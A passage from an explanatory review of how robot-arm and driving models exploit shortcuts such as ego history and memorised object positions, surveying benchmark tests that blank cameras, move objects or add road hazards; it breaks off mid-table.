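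π0.5 controlled a real WidowX arm and put a block in a bowl in all ten normal trials. It succeeded in nine of ten trials when the scene camera's image was black and five of ten when it was frozen, but in none when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. The model also depended more on the wrist camera than the scene camera in simulation, although ten real-arm trials per condition are too few for precise comparisons.

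These experiments also provide the best evidence on how much a blank image disturbs a model just because it is unfamiliar. With the scene camera black, π0.5 completed 22.7% of the Spatial tasks. Suh and colleagues then replaced the network's representation of the black image with the average representation of ordinary training images. That average contains nothing about the current scene, but the success rate rose to 64.7%. Since the normal rate is about 95%, more than half of the drop came from the model's reaction to black frames. The same replacement reduced GR00T's success under blackout, so the average representation is not a neutral substitute for every model.

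Training can remove even more of the effect. After training in which a black frame replaced a camera image in 20% of examples, π0.5 completed 94.7% of tasks with the scene camera blacked out. The training may have made the model less sensitive to black frames, improved its use of the wrist camera, or both. Either way, the original model's failure did not mean that the tasks were impossible without the scene camera.

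Unfamiliar inputs tend to make performance drop further, so a collapse in performance is weaker evidence that the model needs the input that was taken away. Unfamiliarity is less of a problem when performance barely changes, because a model unaffected by an image unlike any it has seen is probably not using the image much.

### Driving questions without pictures

Several groups have proposed using VLMs to make driving systems explain their decisions. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested whether such explanations depend on the road scene. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 images and 20,498 questions. They ran 12 VLMs in 17 settings: normal images, images with one of 15 kinds of damage, such as fog or a failed camera, and a "text-only" setting in which every image was black. GPT-3.5 graded the answers out of 100, giving credit for both the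 choice and the explanation.

GPT-4o scored 75.8 on planning questions with normal images and 73.2 with black ones. Its score for predicting what other road users would do fell from 51.3 to 49.1. Its scores on the other two tasks, perceiving the scene and predicting the car's own behaviour, were slightly higher with black images. Other models' scores fell further. The largest version of Qwen2-VL dropped from 49.4 to 5.6 on prediction, but only from 61.3 to 53.4 on planning. Planning questions may be easier to answer without seeing the scene because advice that comes from a language prior, such as keeping a safe distance, suits nearly any scene.

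A grader that rewards good explanations might also give credit for fluent guesses, so Xie and colleagues separately counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions. On perception questions, where guessing among three options would give about 33%, GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with images and 59.5% without. People with normal images got 93.3%. The wording of the questions must therefore have contained clues, likely including the camera name and the object's position in the picture. But the images contained much more information, which people used and GPT-4o did not.

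On questions about what the car itself would do next, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with images and 24.0% without them, while guessing among the four options would give 25%. The lack of a clear drop means very little here, because accuracy with images was already about the same as guessing.

DriveBench draws on DriveLM-nuScenes, in which "going straight" is the right answer to about 78.6% of questions about the car's behaviour, so a model could score above 70% by always choosing it. Xie and colleagues resampled the questions to make the answers more balanced, so this skew should explain little of the DriveBench scores. It could still affect any model fine-tuned on the original data.

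The VLMs often recognised that an image was damaged but took the damage into account only when the prompt mentioned it. When Xie and colleagues named the damage in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage, typically by 4 to 14 points. Some models answered that they could not tell from such an image, which lowers accuracy but is desirable in a driving system. These models are now several generations old, and their answers were not used to steer a car, so the results are only indirect evidence about driving VLAs.

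### Ego history in place of cameras

The best-known driving result from removing an input concerns open-loop scoring, which compares one predicted path with the path a human driver took. Many researchers used nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 short recordings from Boston and Singapore, for this scoring. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network without cameras. Its input was 21 numbers describing the car's past path, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. Its average error over the next three seconds was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a leading camera-based network at the time.

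Some of that accuracy came from the driving command, which contained part of the answer. As was usual on nuScenes, the command was "turn left" if the human driver went on to move more than two metres to the left within three seconds. Without the command, the error was still only 0.35 metres. The network collided slightly more often than VAD, in 0.19% of cases against 0.14%, but the difference is only two or three of the 4,819 samples. Zhai and colleagues call their own network an impractical toy and attribute its success to flaws in the evaluation.

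Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, obtained a similar result without using the past path, and explained it by noting that the car drives straight in 73.9% of nuScenes. They also tested a trained model, VAD, by blanking all its camera images while leaving its speed input unchanged. Its object detection fell to zero, but its average path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Because blank images would normally exaggerate a model's dependence on its cameras, this small increase is strong evidence of an ego-history shortcut.

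Halving the speed given to VAD instead raised the error to 3.19 metres. That result is harder to interpret. The planned path should be shorter if the car really is travelling at half the speed, so even a model with good vision might respond to the false speed.

The choice of score also affects how harmless the missing images seem. With blank images, VAD's predicted collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, and the rate at which its path crossed the edge of the road rose from 2.47% to 3.71%. Both are increases of at least half, but the average distance error hardly reflects them.

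Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, extended the method to driving VLMs. They built a training set of about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a larger collection of real driving, and fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL with different inputs missing. Some versions also learned to write a reasoning trace. Song and colleagues call the ego history and navigation goal "textual priors", but both inputs describe the current drive rather than expectations from training. The table shows their results for a three-second horizon, with scores out of 100. In closed-loop scoring, the model acts and responds repeatedly, but in this test the other traffic replayed its recorded movements whatever the car did.

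| Inputs | Reasoning trace | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, ego history, navigation goal | Yes | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.15% |
| Images, ego history, navigation goal | No | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.55% |
| Ego history, navigation goal | No | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.45% |
| Images, current speed, navigation goal | Yes | 82.8 | 87.9 | 5.09% |
| Images, navigation goal | Yes | 57.7 | 81.3 | 5.27% |
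| Images | Yes | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.58% |

The model without images did as well as the models with them, and the reasoning trace made no clear difference either. Song and colleagues found the same pattern with a second VLM, LLaVA-1.6.

The image-free model's success shows only that these test drives did not require images, and the models that had images might still have used them. To check, Song and colleagues took the finished model with all its inputs and swapped its images for those of a contradictory scene. Its scores stayed at 92.4 and 92.3, so it evidently used the images very little in choosing a path.

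The large losses in the last two rows are weaker evidence of a shortcut, because any model would need the car's speed and still images don't show it. Losing speed information hurts the open-loop score most, since that score depends on matching the human's path closely. In closed loop, the model with only images still scored 79.2, but without a comparison model that also lacked images, it is unclear how much of that score came from the images.

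Another of their tests gives better evidence that the models lean on ego history too heavily. They added a small sideways speed, a tenth of the forward speed, to the ego state of a version that had undergone additional reinforcement learning. The end of its planned path moved by 5.89 metres on average, more than twice as far as the false speed would itself have carried the car. The images continued to show the car's true heading, but the model did not use them to correct the error. (Cercola and colleagues removed the cameras and ego history from Alpamayo-1.5 as part of their examination of its internal activations.)

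### What driving benchmarks now require

Researchers responded to the nuScenes results by changing both the scenes and the scoring. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that excludes most of the scenes a car could handle by keeping its speed and direction. That simple rule scored 79% before the filtering and 22% afterwards, while human drivers went from 91% to 95%. NAVSIM simulates each planned path for four seconds and gives it a score of

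NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12,

where each term lies between 0 and 1. NC is for avoiding collisions and DAC for staying on the road. Because these two multiply everything else, a plan that hits another road user scores zero however good it is otherwise. The remaining terms are for progress, time to collision and comfort.

The filtering works against models that have only ego history. But Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, found that a model can still do very well without seeing the current traffic. They replaced the images used by DrivoR, a camera-based planner, with stored representations from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same place. These could show the road layout and whether the road tends to be crowded, but not which vehicles were present. DrivoR scored 93.7 with its cameras, 91.1 with the stored representations and 72.9 with ego history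 alone.

The car seldom ran into the vehicle ahead, even when it could not see it. Löwens and colleagues give two reasons. The memory-based model drove more cautiously, and its ego history often showed that the human driver had already begun to brake. Continuing to brake is usually enough to avoid a collision over four seconds. NAVSIM removed the scenes where holding a constant speed works, but kept many in which the human's reaction to the traffic was already visible in the car's motion.

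*DriveZero* (2026) reports a NAVSIM score of 95.3, above the human drivers' 94.8. Given the memory experiment, that score alone isn't enough to show that the model responds to traffic as well as people do.

Benchmarks now differ mainly in how far a model's actions affect the rest of its test. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based scores, because the model plans once and gets no feedback. The second version adds a follow-up stage with synthetic images. Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop. Its 220 simulated routes each start from a standstill, so a model can't infer a human driver's next move from the initial ego history. In Löwens and colleagues' tests, DrivoR completed 30.5% of these routes successfully with cameras, 9.5% with memories and 2.4% with neither. Zhai and colleagues' camera-free network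 completed none.

Open-loop scores can be informative if the scenes are varied enough. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the same camera-free network had the largest path error of the models tested and also drove worst in closed loop, with a success rate of 1%. Closed-loop testing is not sufficient if the routes are easy. On mostly straight routes derived from nuScenes, with episodes of up to 56 seconds, the memory-based model scored 32.2, compared with 36.4 for the model with cameras.

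Löwens and colleagues' results on RealEngine, another simulator, separate the effect of closed-loop driving from that of harder traffic. On 14 scenes taken from NAVSIM, the memory-based model scored 87.1 in open loop and the camera-based model 86.6. In closed loop on the same scenes, the memory-based model fell to 72.3 and the camera-based model rose to 88.2. In 21 further tests that added road users to the recorded scenes, the memory-based model scored 28.1 and the camera-based model 53.8. Cameras made the most difference in the added traffic, but the camera-based model still coped poorly with it.

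## Tests that move, remove or rename objects for a robot arm

A counterfactual scene test can show how a model uses an input, whereas removing the input can only show that the model depends on it. Researchers leave every input in place, change one relevant thing in the scene or the request, and compare what the model does before and after.

Suppose the butter was always in the same place in the demonstrations that asked for it. Researchers could move the butter and keep the instruction, or they could leave the scene unchanged and ask for the orange juice. The juice is in the background of this scene, but it was somewhere else in the demonstrations that asked for it. The table shows where the arm should go under each explanation.

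| Explanation | Butter moved, same request | Same scene, juice requested |
|---|---|---|
| Scene shortcut | Butter's old place | Butter's place |
| Instruction shortcut | Butter's old place | Juice's place in training |
| Visual grounding | Butter's new place | Juice's current place |

If the arm returns to the butter's old place after the butter has moved, either shortcut could be the cause. The new request distinguishes the two shortcuts if the three places in the last column are different. Recording where the hand goes also helps, because dropping the right object and grasping the wrong one both count as failures in a success rate.

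### Moved objects and new tasks in LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark LIBERO-PRO alters LIBERO's tasks by changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. They run 50 episodes per task. When objects were moved in the Goal suite, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded in 38% of episodes. In one illustration, they put alphabet soup where the salad dressing usually stands, and the arm grasped the soup.

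The benchmark's scores for reworded instructions and new tasks need correcting. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen and colleagues describe an error in the released code, which the maintainers have acknowledged. The program read the instruction from a file name, so the model still received the original instruction when the benchmark reworded it or set a new task. When the task was new, the simulator scored the model on that task. Any model would have appeared unaffected by rewording and unable to do new tasks. The error does not affect the tests with moved objects, which keep the original instruction.

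Chen and colleagues fixed the code and tested π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. The table shows success rates for π0.5, with those for GR00T-N1.7 in brackets.

| Change | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% (93.6%) | 98.6% (95.6%) | 96.4% (94.2%) | 91.8% (89.0%) |
| Reworded instruction | 98.0% (88.8%) | 99.0% (97.6%) | 94.6% (93.8%) | 90.8% (88.4%) |
| New object appearance | 98.0% (93.0%) | 94.4% (86.0%) | 88.8% (76.0%) | 66.8% (54.6%) |
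| Swapped positions | 46.6% (1.2%) | 18.2% (0.0%) | 34.2% (2.2%) | 9.4% (0.2%) |
| New task | 53.0% (51.4%) | 11.0% (9.0%) | 21.2% (10.0%) | 17.0% (10.2%) |

As the redundancy argument predicts, both models usually do well when the practised motion is still correct and much worse when the change makes that motion wrong. The new tasks were feasible, at least on Object, where a scripted program that knew the objects' true positions completed 90 of 100 episodes. Zhang and colleagues ran π0.5 on three of the four suites themselves, and their scores for swapped positions and new tasks were within about two points of these.

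The coding error might also explain why the motion barely changed under nonsense instructions, since it is unclear which code produced that example. OpenVLA-OFT scored 98% on Object with an empty instruction, which is firmer evidence that a model can ignore the instruction. The follow-up benchmark *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), by much of the same team, presents the early examples as a reason for systematic testing and no longer as proof that the models memorised their tasks.

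### New requests in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues introduced the LIBERO-CF benchmark in *When Vision Overrides Language*. It leaves LIBERO's layouts mostly unchanged but gives the robot a different instruction that is possible in the scene. Its 50 tasks are divided into four suites: former background objects as targets, different target objects, longer sequences with new targets, and objects absent from the robot's fine-tuning data. For each episode, Fang and colleagues record whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether it touched the object from the scene's original task.

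OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7% of episodes and the original one in 83.6%. It completed the requested task in 0.4% and the original task in 78.6%. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% and the original one in 65.6%, and it completed the requested task in 13.2% and the original task in 60.9%. Because both models usually completed the original task, random error or general clumsiness is an unlikely explanation.

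Results varied widely between suites. When the requested object was a former background object, π0 touched it in 70.9% of episodes in the Spatial scenes but in only 6.0% in the Object scenes. Scores also depend on the criterion. π0.5 averaged 17.7% over three of the suites when Zhang and colleagues counted only episodes in which the first object the gripper closed on was the requested one, compared with 23.8% when Fang and colleagues counted any touch.

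Fang and colleagues then removed the original task's object from the Spatial scenes and gave the same new instructions. On average, the three models touched the requested object in 64.4% of episodes, up from 39.0%, and succeeded in 40.0%, up from 20.0%. The arm had evidently been going to the familiar object instead. But OpenVLA-OFT still touched the requested object in only 31.9% of episodes, so the familiar object was not its only problem.

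Fang and colleagues attribute these failures to the scene shortcut. That explanation fits OpenVLA-OFT well, but touching the original object is weaker evidence of it in the π models. In the training demonstrations for LIBERO's Object suite, the requested object is always at one of two positions. If the newly requested juice and the scene's original butter shared a position in training, an arm that goes to the juice's training position will touch the butter. The benchmark would then count an instruction shortcut as a return to the original task.

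### Where six models close the gripper

Zhang and colleagues avoided this overlap by choosing five pairs of scene and request in which the two shortcuts lead to different places. They compared OpenVLA-OFT, two compact VLAs (TurboVLA and SmolVLA), and three π models, including π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs motion as tokens. For each episode, they recorded where the gripper first closed. In the first test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction the same. In the second, they kept the scene the same and requested a different object in it.

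| Model | Episodes per test | Object moved: closed at old place | Object moved: closed on the object | New request: closed at the scene's usual target | New request: closed at the requested object's training place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 |
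| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 |

Five of the models looked alike in the first test but differed in the second. There, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and, in most episodes, SmolVLA went where the scene's original task would have sent them, while the π models went where the newly named object had stood in training. Only π0.5 closed on the requested object itself, in two of 200 episodes.

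Both shortcuts can occur in the same model. When given a new request, π0.5 went to the scene's usual target in 36 episodes, and SmolVLA went to where the requested object had been in training in 30 episodes. The terms "scene shortcut" and "instruction shortcut" therefore describe episodes better than they describe models.

π0.5 is also the only one of the six that ever reached a moved object, although 14 of its 42 reaches are doubtful. In those, the swap had put the object at the other of the suite's two training positions, where the arm might have gone out of habit. When Zhang and colleagues extended the test to all ten objects, with 50 episodes each, the results varied sharply by object. π0.5 reached the cream cheese every time, the butter in half the episodes, the alphabet soup in 42% and the orange juice in 28%, but it never reached any of the other six. The cream cheese and the butter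 were again at the other training position.

A success can be misleading in the same way. In LIBERO-PRO's new-task test on Object, π0 succeeded in 94% of episodes when the instruction asked for the alphabet soup, and in none when it asked for any of the other nine objects. The instruction shortcut would produce this score if the soup was where it had been in training.

These tests identify what determines the destination, but they don't show whether the model has registered the object's new position. Zhang and colleagues investigated that question by examining the models' internals.

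### How far vision can correct the arm

All the models can handle the small shifts in LIBERO's standard tests. But when Zhou and colleagues moved objects by increasing amounts, OpenVLA and π0 no longer succeeded beyond 0.2 units, and π0.5 no longer succeeded beyond about 0.4 (20 and 40 centimetres, if the units are metres).

Zhang and colleagues measured how often the arm reached the target object instead of how often it completed the task. They moved the bowl, cream cheese and wine bottle of the Goal suite to six new places each and left the old places empty, so no other object could attract the arm there. π0.5 reached the object in all episodes when the object had moved less than 20 centimetres, in 55% at 20 to 30 centimetres and in 24% beyond that. The rates for π0 were 42.5%, 0% and 0%. Although π0.5 always reached the object in the nearest group, it completed fewer than half of the tasks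 there.

The groups contain different objects, so distance is not the only factor in these figures. Three of the four nearest placements involve the cream cheese, and three of the four in the middle group involve the bowl. Two of the wine bottle's new places were 41.5 centimetres from the old one, and π0.5 reached the bottle in seven of ten episodes at one and in none at the other. A larger test with ten objects from the Object suite still shows a steep decline with distance. π0.5 reached the object in 179 of 200 episodes when it was moved less than 20 centimetres, in 16 of 143 at 20 to 30 centimetres, and in none of 246 beyond 30.

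When Chen and colleagues moved the requested object by 10 centimetres, π0.5 followed it in 25 of 30 episodes, which shows that the model does more than replay a fixed path. When they instead swapped the object with another, the arm did what it had done in training in 25 of 30 episodes.

They then combined the two changes in nine episodes, placing another object 10 centimetres from the requested object's usual place. The arm moved smoothly to this wrong object all nine times, so the camera image still guided the hand. In terms of action authority, the position of whatever stood near the usual place strongly affected the final movement, while the requested object's position had little effect on the choice of destination.

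Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model uses vision mainly to refine the movement once the hand is near an object, so it can correct for a short displacement of the object but not a long one.

Chen and colleagues measured how common this behaviour is by altering scenes and instructions and having a person label 381 episodes of π0.5. The arm carried out the original task in 52% of episodes, a different task from the training data in 15%, and joined pieces of several tasks in about 1%. In 27%, it did or nearly did what the altered task required, and the remaining 4% had no recognisable plan. A second person labelled 117 of the episodes and agreed with the first 91% of the time on whether the arm had followed a familiar behaviour. For GR00T-N1.7, 73% of episodes followed familiar behaviours.

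These percentages depend on which alterations the researchers chose, so they are not failure rates for ordinary use. The 15% is still informative about how the model uses instructions. In the Goal suite, where all the tasks share one scene, the arm switched to another trained task in 44 of 120 episodes. A model that ignored the instruction would not be expected to switch, so the altered words did affect what the arm did. However, they led it to perform another familiar task instead of the one requested.

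### Changes of wording

If an instruction works partly as a label for a stored behaviour, small changes in wording might matter more than their meaning would suggest. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) searched for such cases by generating many versions of each instruction and testing each one repeatedly. π0.5 succeeded in all 50 episodes when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" in another instruction lowered its success rate by 56 percentage points. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised π0's success rate by 44 points.

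Vocabulary could explain the "hot plate" result, since a model may not link the phrase to a stove, or may link it to a dinner plate. It cannot explain another of their examples, in which "fire up the stove" worked every time and "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time. "Turn on the stove" is also the instruction for one of LIBERO's Goal tasks, which π0.5 completed in all 50 of Zhang and colleagues' episodes, so the 6% probably comes from a different scene. One untested explanation is that the familiar phrase sent the arm to where the stove stands in the Goal scene, while the unfamiliar one did not.

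These findings differ from the corrected LIBERO-PRO scores, where rewording hardly mattered, because Watts and Cui searched for harmful wordings, whereas LIBERO-PRO uses ordinary paraphrases. A model can cope with most paraphrases and still fail badly on a few. Watts and Cui also did not correct for the number of comparisons. With 426 candidate pairs for π0.5, chance alone would yield about 21 apparently significant differences. Chance could not produce a gap between 100% and 2%, but it may explain some of the smaller gaps.

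π0.5 was sensitive to wording mostly on the tasks it had been trained on. On those tasks, 44% of the candidate pairs differed significantly, compared with 5% on other LIBERO tasks, about the rate expected by chance. Deliberately convoluted wording lowered success from 97% to 47% on trained tasks, but only from 52% to 48% on the others. Watts and Cui infer that the model attends to language mainly where it was trained to.

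Rewording an instruction can also reveal skills that the usual wording doesn't. On 12 simulated tasks, π0 did 21 points worse when the instruction contained an object name that was missing from its training data. With the best wording for each task, the gap fell to 3 points, so most of the gap had little to do with the arm's ability to handle the objects. Watts and Cui had a language model turn results like these into 10 to 20 rewriting rules, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish". Using the rules to rewrite each instruction once before the episode raised π0's success by a relative 16% to 27% on tasks not used to make the rules.

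Models also make little use of instructions on *how* to perform a task. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected failed episodes from five VLAs in SimplerEnv and reran them with written corrective advice, such as where to grasp, and also with the opposite advice. Across the three general-purpose models, 12.8% of the failures became successes with the right advice and 11.8% with the wrong advice. The difference was not statistically significant for any of the five models, although four did slightly better with the right advice. Simply retrying with new random noise succeeded in 28.2% of cases, but that comparison is less fair because the runs with advice reused the noise from the failed attempt.

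### Scenes in which the instruction is necessary

For *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) built training data in which the scene alone does not identify the task. Their benchmark has 75 tasks in six types of scene, and four of the six support 16 tasks each. Knowing the scene leaves an average of 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task, compared with 0.88 bits in LIBERO. A model therefore has to use the instruction to do well even on the training tasks.

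Guo and colleagues fine-tuned nine models on 3,750 demonstrations and scored *intent* (whether the arm attempted the right thing) separately from execution. In scenes where the instruction identified an object by its position relative to others, π0 scored 98.2% for intent on familiar layouts and π0.5 scored 99.1%. When the researchers swapped objects and kept the instruction, π0 fell to 0.0% and π0.5 to 45.5%. π0.5 had learned to use the instruction, since its score on familiar layouts was only 16.0% without it.

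A model that needs the instruction to do the task can therefore still use it to recall a memorized position. The redundancy argument predicts this whenever each instruction is still paired with a fixed position. Guo and colleagues did not test whether more varied training layouts would help.

In another set of scenes, where the instruction describes objects by colour, size and shape, π0 still had an intent score of 77.5% after a swap, so the 0.0% does not represent its behaviour in general. The 0.0% in the first set may partly reflect trouble with phrases such as "to the left of". In the second set, new combinations of familiar words were harder than swaps. With the layout unchanged, π0 fell to 36.3% and π0.5 to 32.4%.

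Perception may also be part of the problem. Guo and colleagues asked the VLM underlying π0.5 twenty questions about the objects in these scenes. It answered one correctly before robot training and three after, though the format of the questions may have contributed to the low scores. A stronger VLM, Qwen3-VL, answered 19 correctly, but a robot model built on it scored only 6.3% for intent after a swap, far below π0.5, so a backbone that can describe the scene is evidently not enough.

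### Real arms and newer models

Nearly all of these results come from simulated tabletops. The closest test on a real robot is Chen and colleagues' experiment with a UR5e arm. They trained a policy on 400 demonstrations in a single layout. The policy succeeded in all 40 trials in that layout and in 19 of 20 trials with a reworded instruction, but in only 3 of 40 with the object at positions absent from training and 4 of 20 with objects swapped.

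The contrast between rewording and moving objects is the same as in simulation, and a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few trials. A policy trained on the same number of demonstrations across several layouts usually succeeded at the new positions, so the arm could physically reach them. But the success counts don't show where the arm went when it failed. It may have returned to the old position, as in simulation, or just missed the object.

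The other real-robot evidence is weaker. Guo and colleagues tested π0.5 on eight instructions from its training and eight new ones about the same objects, with five trials each. The model succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with the trained instructions and 6 of 40 with the new ones. But the new instructions involved a different mix of picking and stacking, so the tasks may have been physically harder. Fang and colleagues' real-robot trials mainly measure how much a guidance method helps.

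Models should learn the same shortcuts wherever their training data have the same redundancy, and the UR5e result supports this. The failure rates in simulation are much less likely to carry over, because the models tested on LIBERO were fine-tuned on a small set of tasks with nearly fixed layouts. A robot trained across many homes would have seen butter in many places. Guo and colleagues note that π0.7's developers report better instruction following with more diverse data, though in a different setting.

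Newer designs still lose much of their performance when objects are moved. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests 17 models on eight tasks. Several of the models are "world-action models", which predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. The models succeed in 64% to 98% of episodes on unaltered tasks, but only 25% to 64% in the category that includes moved objects and destinations. That category also includes other changes, such as added obstacles, so these scores are only a rough guide to the effect of moving objects.

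The benchmark also moves things while the robot is working. LingBot-VA, the world-action model with the highest average score under these mid-task changes, succeeded in 56.7% of episodes when the destination was moved before the task began and in 29.2% when it was moved during the task.

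## Tests that change the road scene for a driving model

Researchers also run counterfactual scene tests on driving models, in which they change what is on the road or how the road looks. Putting a real pedestrian in front of a moving car would be too dangerous, so they edit recorded camera images or build the scene in a simulator.

### New weather for models that answer questions

*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six small open VLMs (2 to 8 billion parameters) on 26,788 yes/no questions about road scenes. A typical question is whether the driver should turn on the headlights. The study also re-rendered clear daytime photographs with fog, rain or snow and compared the models' answers.

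Depending on the model, the answer changed in 13.4% to 39.3% of the pairs, while the best accuracy on the weather questions was 78.3%. Gangisetty and colleagues conclude that the models respond too little to the scene. But many right answers stay the same in any weather, so an unchanged answer isn't necessarily an error. Fog should change an answer about whether to turn on the headlights, but not one about whether the junction has a traffic light. A higher change rate isn't always better either, since a model that answered by tossing a coin would change its answer in half the pairs. PaliGemma had the highest change rate but was right only 66.7% of the time, less often than three models with lower rates.

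The affirmation gap is more informative. It is a model's accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes" minus its accuracy on those whose right answer is "no". PaliGemma and SmolVLM had the same overall accuracy, but PaliGemma's gap was 2 points and SmolVLM's was −42, because SmolVLM usually answered "no". Moondream tended to answer "yes", with a gap of 29.5 points. It was right 80.2% of the time on night scenes, where precautions are usually needed, and 36.6% on clear days. This tendency could come from a language prior, if questions about precautions make "yes" likely, or just from a general bias towards one answer.

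The models did worse on negated questions, such as whether headlights are *not* required, than on other rewordings. Five of the six scored between 36.6% and 52.2%, and only Qwen2.5-VL, at 73.4%, did clearly better than guessing. LLaVA-OneVision answered 78% of the original questions correctly, so it would have scored 22% on the negated versions if it had always overlooked the "not" and given the same answer to both. It scored 44.2%, so it seems to have taken the negation into account some of the time. These errors concern the wording of the questions, so they are little evidence about whether the models used the image.

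Gangisetty and colleagues did not test larger current models. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested some newer small ones in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, damaging the images much as DriveBench did. On questions from French driving theory tests, fog, glare, blur and a partly covered lens hardly affected Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 55.8% with clean images and at least 53.8% with damaged ones. On questions about objects in nuScenes images, its accuracy fell from 42.1% to 29.5% with glare but only to 40.6% with fog. Alpamayo-1.5, which can also answer questions, fell from 50.0% to between 43.6% and 47.4% on the nuScenes questions. Both models therefore use the image when a question is about particular objects. The steady scores on the theory questions could mean that the model saw well enough through the damage or that it relied on general knowledge of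 driving.

### A stopped vehicle ahead of Alpamayo-1.5

The correct change is clearer for a model that plans a path. If a stationary obstacle appears in the lane, the path should stop short of it or go around it.

Cercola and colleagues built pairs of scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Both scenes in a pair had the same site, car motion and ego history, but only one had a stationary obstacle, 8 to 30 metres ahead. With the obstacle present, 58.1% of the paths that Alpamayo-1.5 planned entered the obstacle's space. At six new sites that looked different, 65.0% did. At 8 metres, most paths braked almost to a stop, but too late. Part of the 58.1% was unavoidable, because a car or lorry at that distance left no room to stop.

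A bad plan may do no harm if the model corrects it a moment later, so Cercola and colleagues also ran the model in closed loop. They used AlpaSim, which reconstructs recorded drives so that a car can take a different path through them, and placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in the lane. The car had a frontal collision in 19 of 24 scenes, up from 6 without the added vehicle. Those six suggest that the model has some trouble in this simulator anyway, but they can't account for the other 13.

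The car had room to stop gently. The steady braking needed to stop from speed *v* within distance *d* is

*a* = *v*² / (2*d*).

A car travelling at 10 metres per second must decelerate at 100/80 = 1.25 metres per second squared to stop within 40 metres. Cercola and colleagues put the required deceleration at 0.35 to 1.4 metres per second squared when the vehicle was 8 to 24 metres ahead and the model was still replanning. Firm braking is about 3 metres per second squared.

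An inserted vehicle may look artificial, so Cercola and colleagues ran another test with a car that was already in the recording. In one run this lead car drove on as recorded, and in the other it stopped at a place where it had actually been. Avoiding the stopped car required braking in 24 of the 38 scenes, and Alpamayo-1.5 hit it in 13 of those 24. The model never hit the lead car when that car drove on. It slowed down by about 2 metres per second compared with the other run, so the stopped car had some action authority but too little. Cercola and colleagues also show that the model's activations contain information about the obstacle and that its motion generator can brake, which makes this an override in the strict sense.

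The researchers looked for the same failure in two models of different design. One of them, Senna, outputs a driving decision in words. It chose to slow down or stop 12% of the time whether or not there was a hazard, even though it often described the stopped vehicle. Changing the speed in its input, however, changed how often it braked.

VaVAM plans from video alone, without language or an explicit speed input. In recorded scenes, its paths overlapped the obstacle much less often than Alpamayo-1.5's. But in closed loop it collided at the same rate as Alpamayo-1.5 in the same scenes, and it left the road in most runs. When the researchers fed it one frame repeatedly, its paths never touched the obstacle, but only because they were too short to reach it. The overlap score can therefore make an unsafe model look safe. VaVAM's collisions also suggest that poor responses to hazards don't require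 a language component, although the models differ in too many ways to establish a common cause.

### Why recorded driving hides the failure

Alpamayo-1.5 looks much safer on recorded driving. In NVIDIA's test recordings, Cercola and colleagues found 273 moments when the car was moving at 4 metres per second or more and a stationary object was 8 to 45 metres ahead in its corridor. Only 2.5% of the planned paths entered the object's space, but most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, which the car did not need to brake for.

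The critical situation is a car still approaching a stationary obstacle in its own lane at speed. Human drivers rarely do this because they slow down early. Under a strict filter, nuScenes contains only a handful of such frames, so failures in them barely affect an average score. When a recording does contain a stop, the ego history usually shows the driver already braking, whereas a simulator can add an obstacle without changing that history.

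The 58.1% figure applies to scenes that Cercola and colleagues designed to require a reaction, and all the hazards in them were synthetic. Such situations are rare, so the figure does not estimate how often a real car would crash.

### Hazards edited into real images

Alpamayo-1.5 learned from real camera images, so it might react poorly in CARLA just because the simulator looks unfamiliar. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by inserting computer-generated pedestrians and cars into real recordings. Each object was placed where the car's front bumper would be 0.5 to 2 seconds later and drawn consistently in every camera view and earlier frame. A standard object detector found the objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images.

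Each model planned once with the object visible and once without it. Theodoridis and colleagues then checked whether each plan was safe with the object present. The table shows how much seeing the object raised the share of safe plans, in percentage points, for objects 2 seconds ahead.

| Model | Source of images | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | 35.7 | 25.7 |
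| Alpamayo 2 | NVIDIA | 15.9 | 25.2 |
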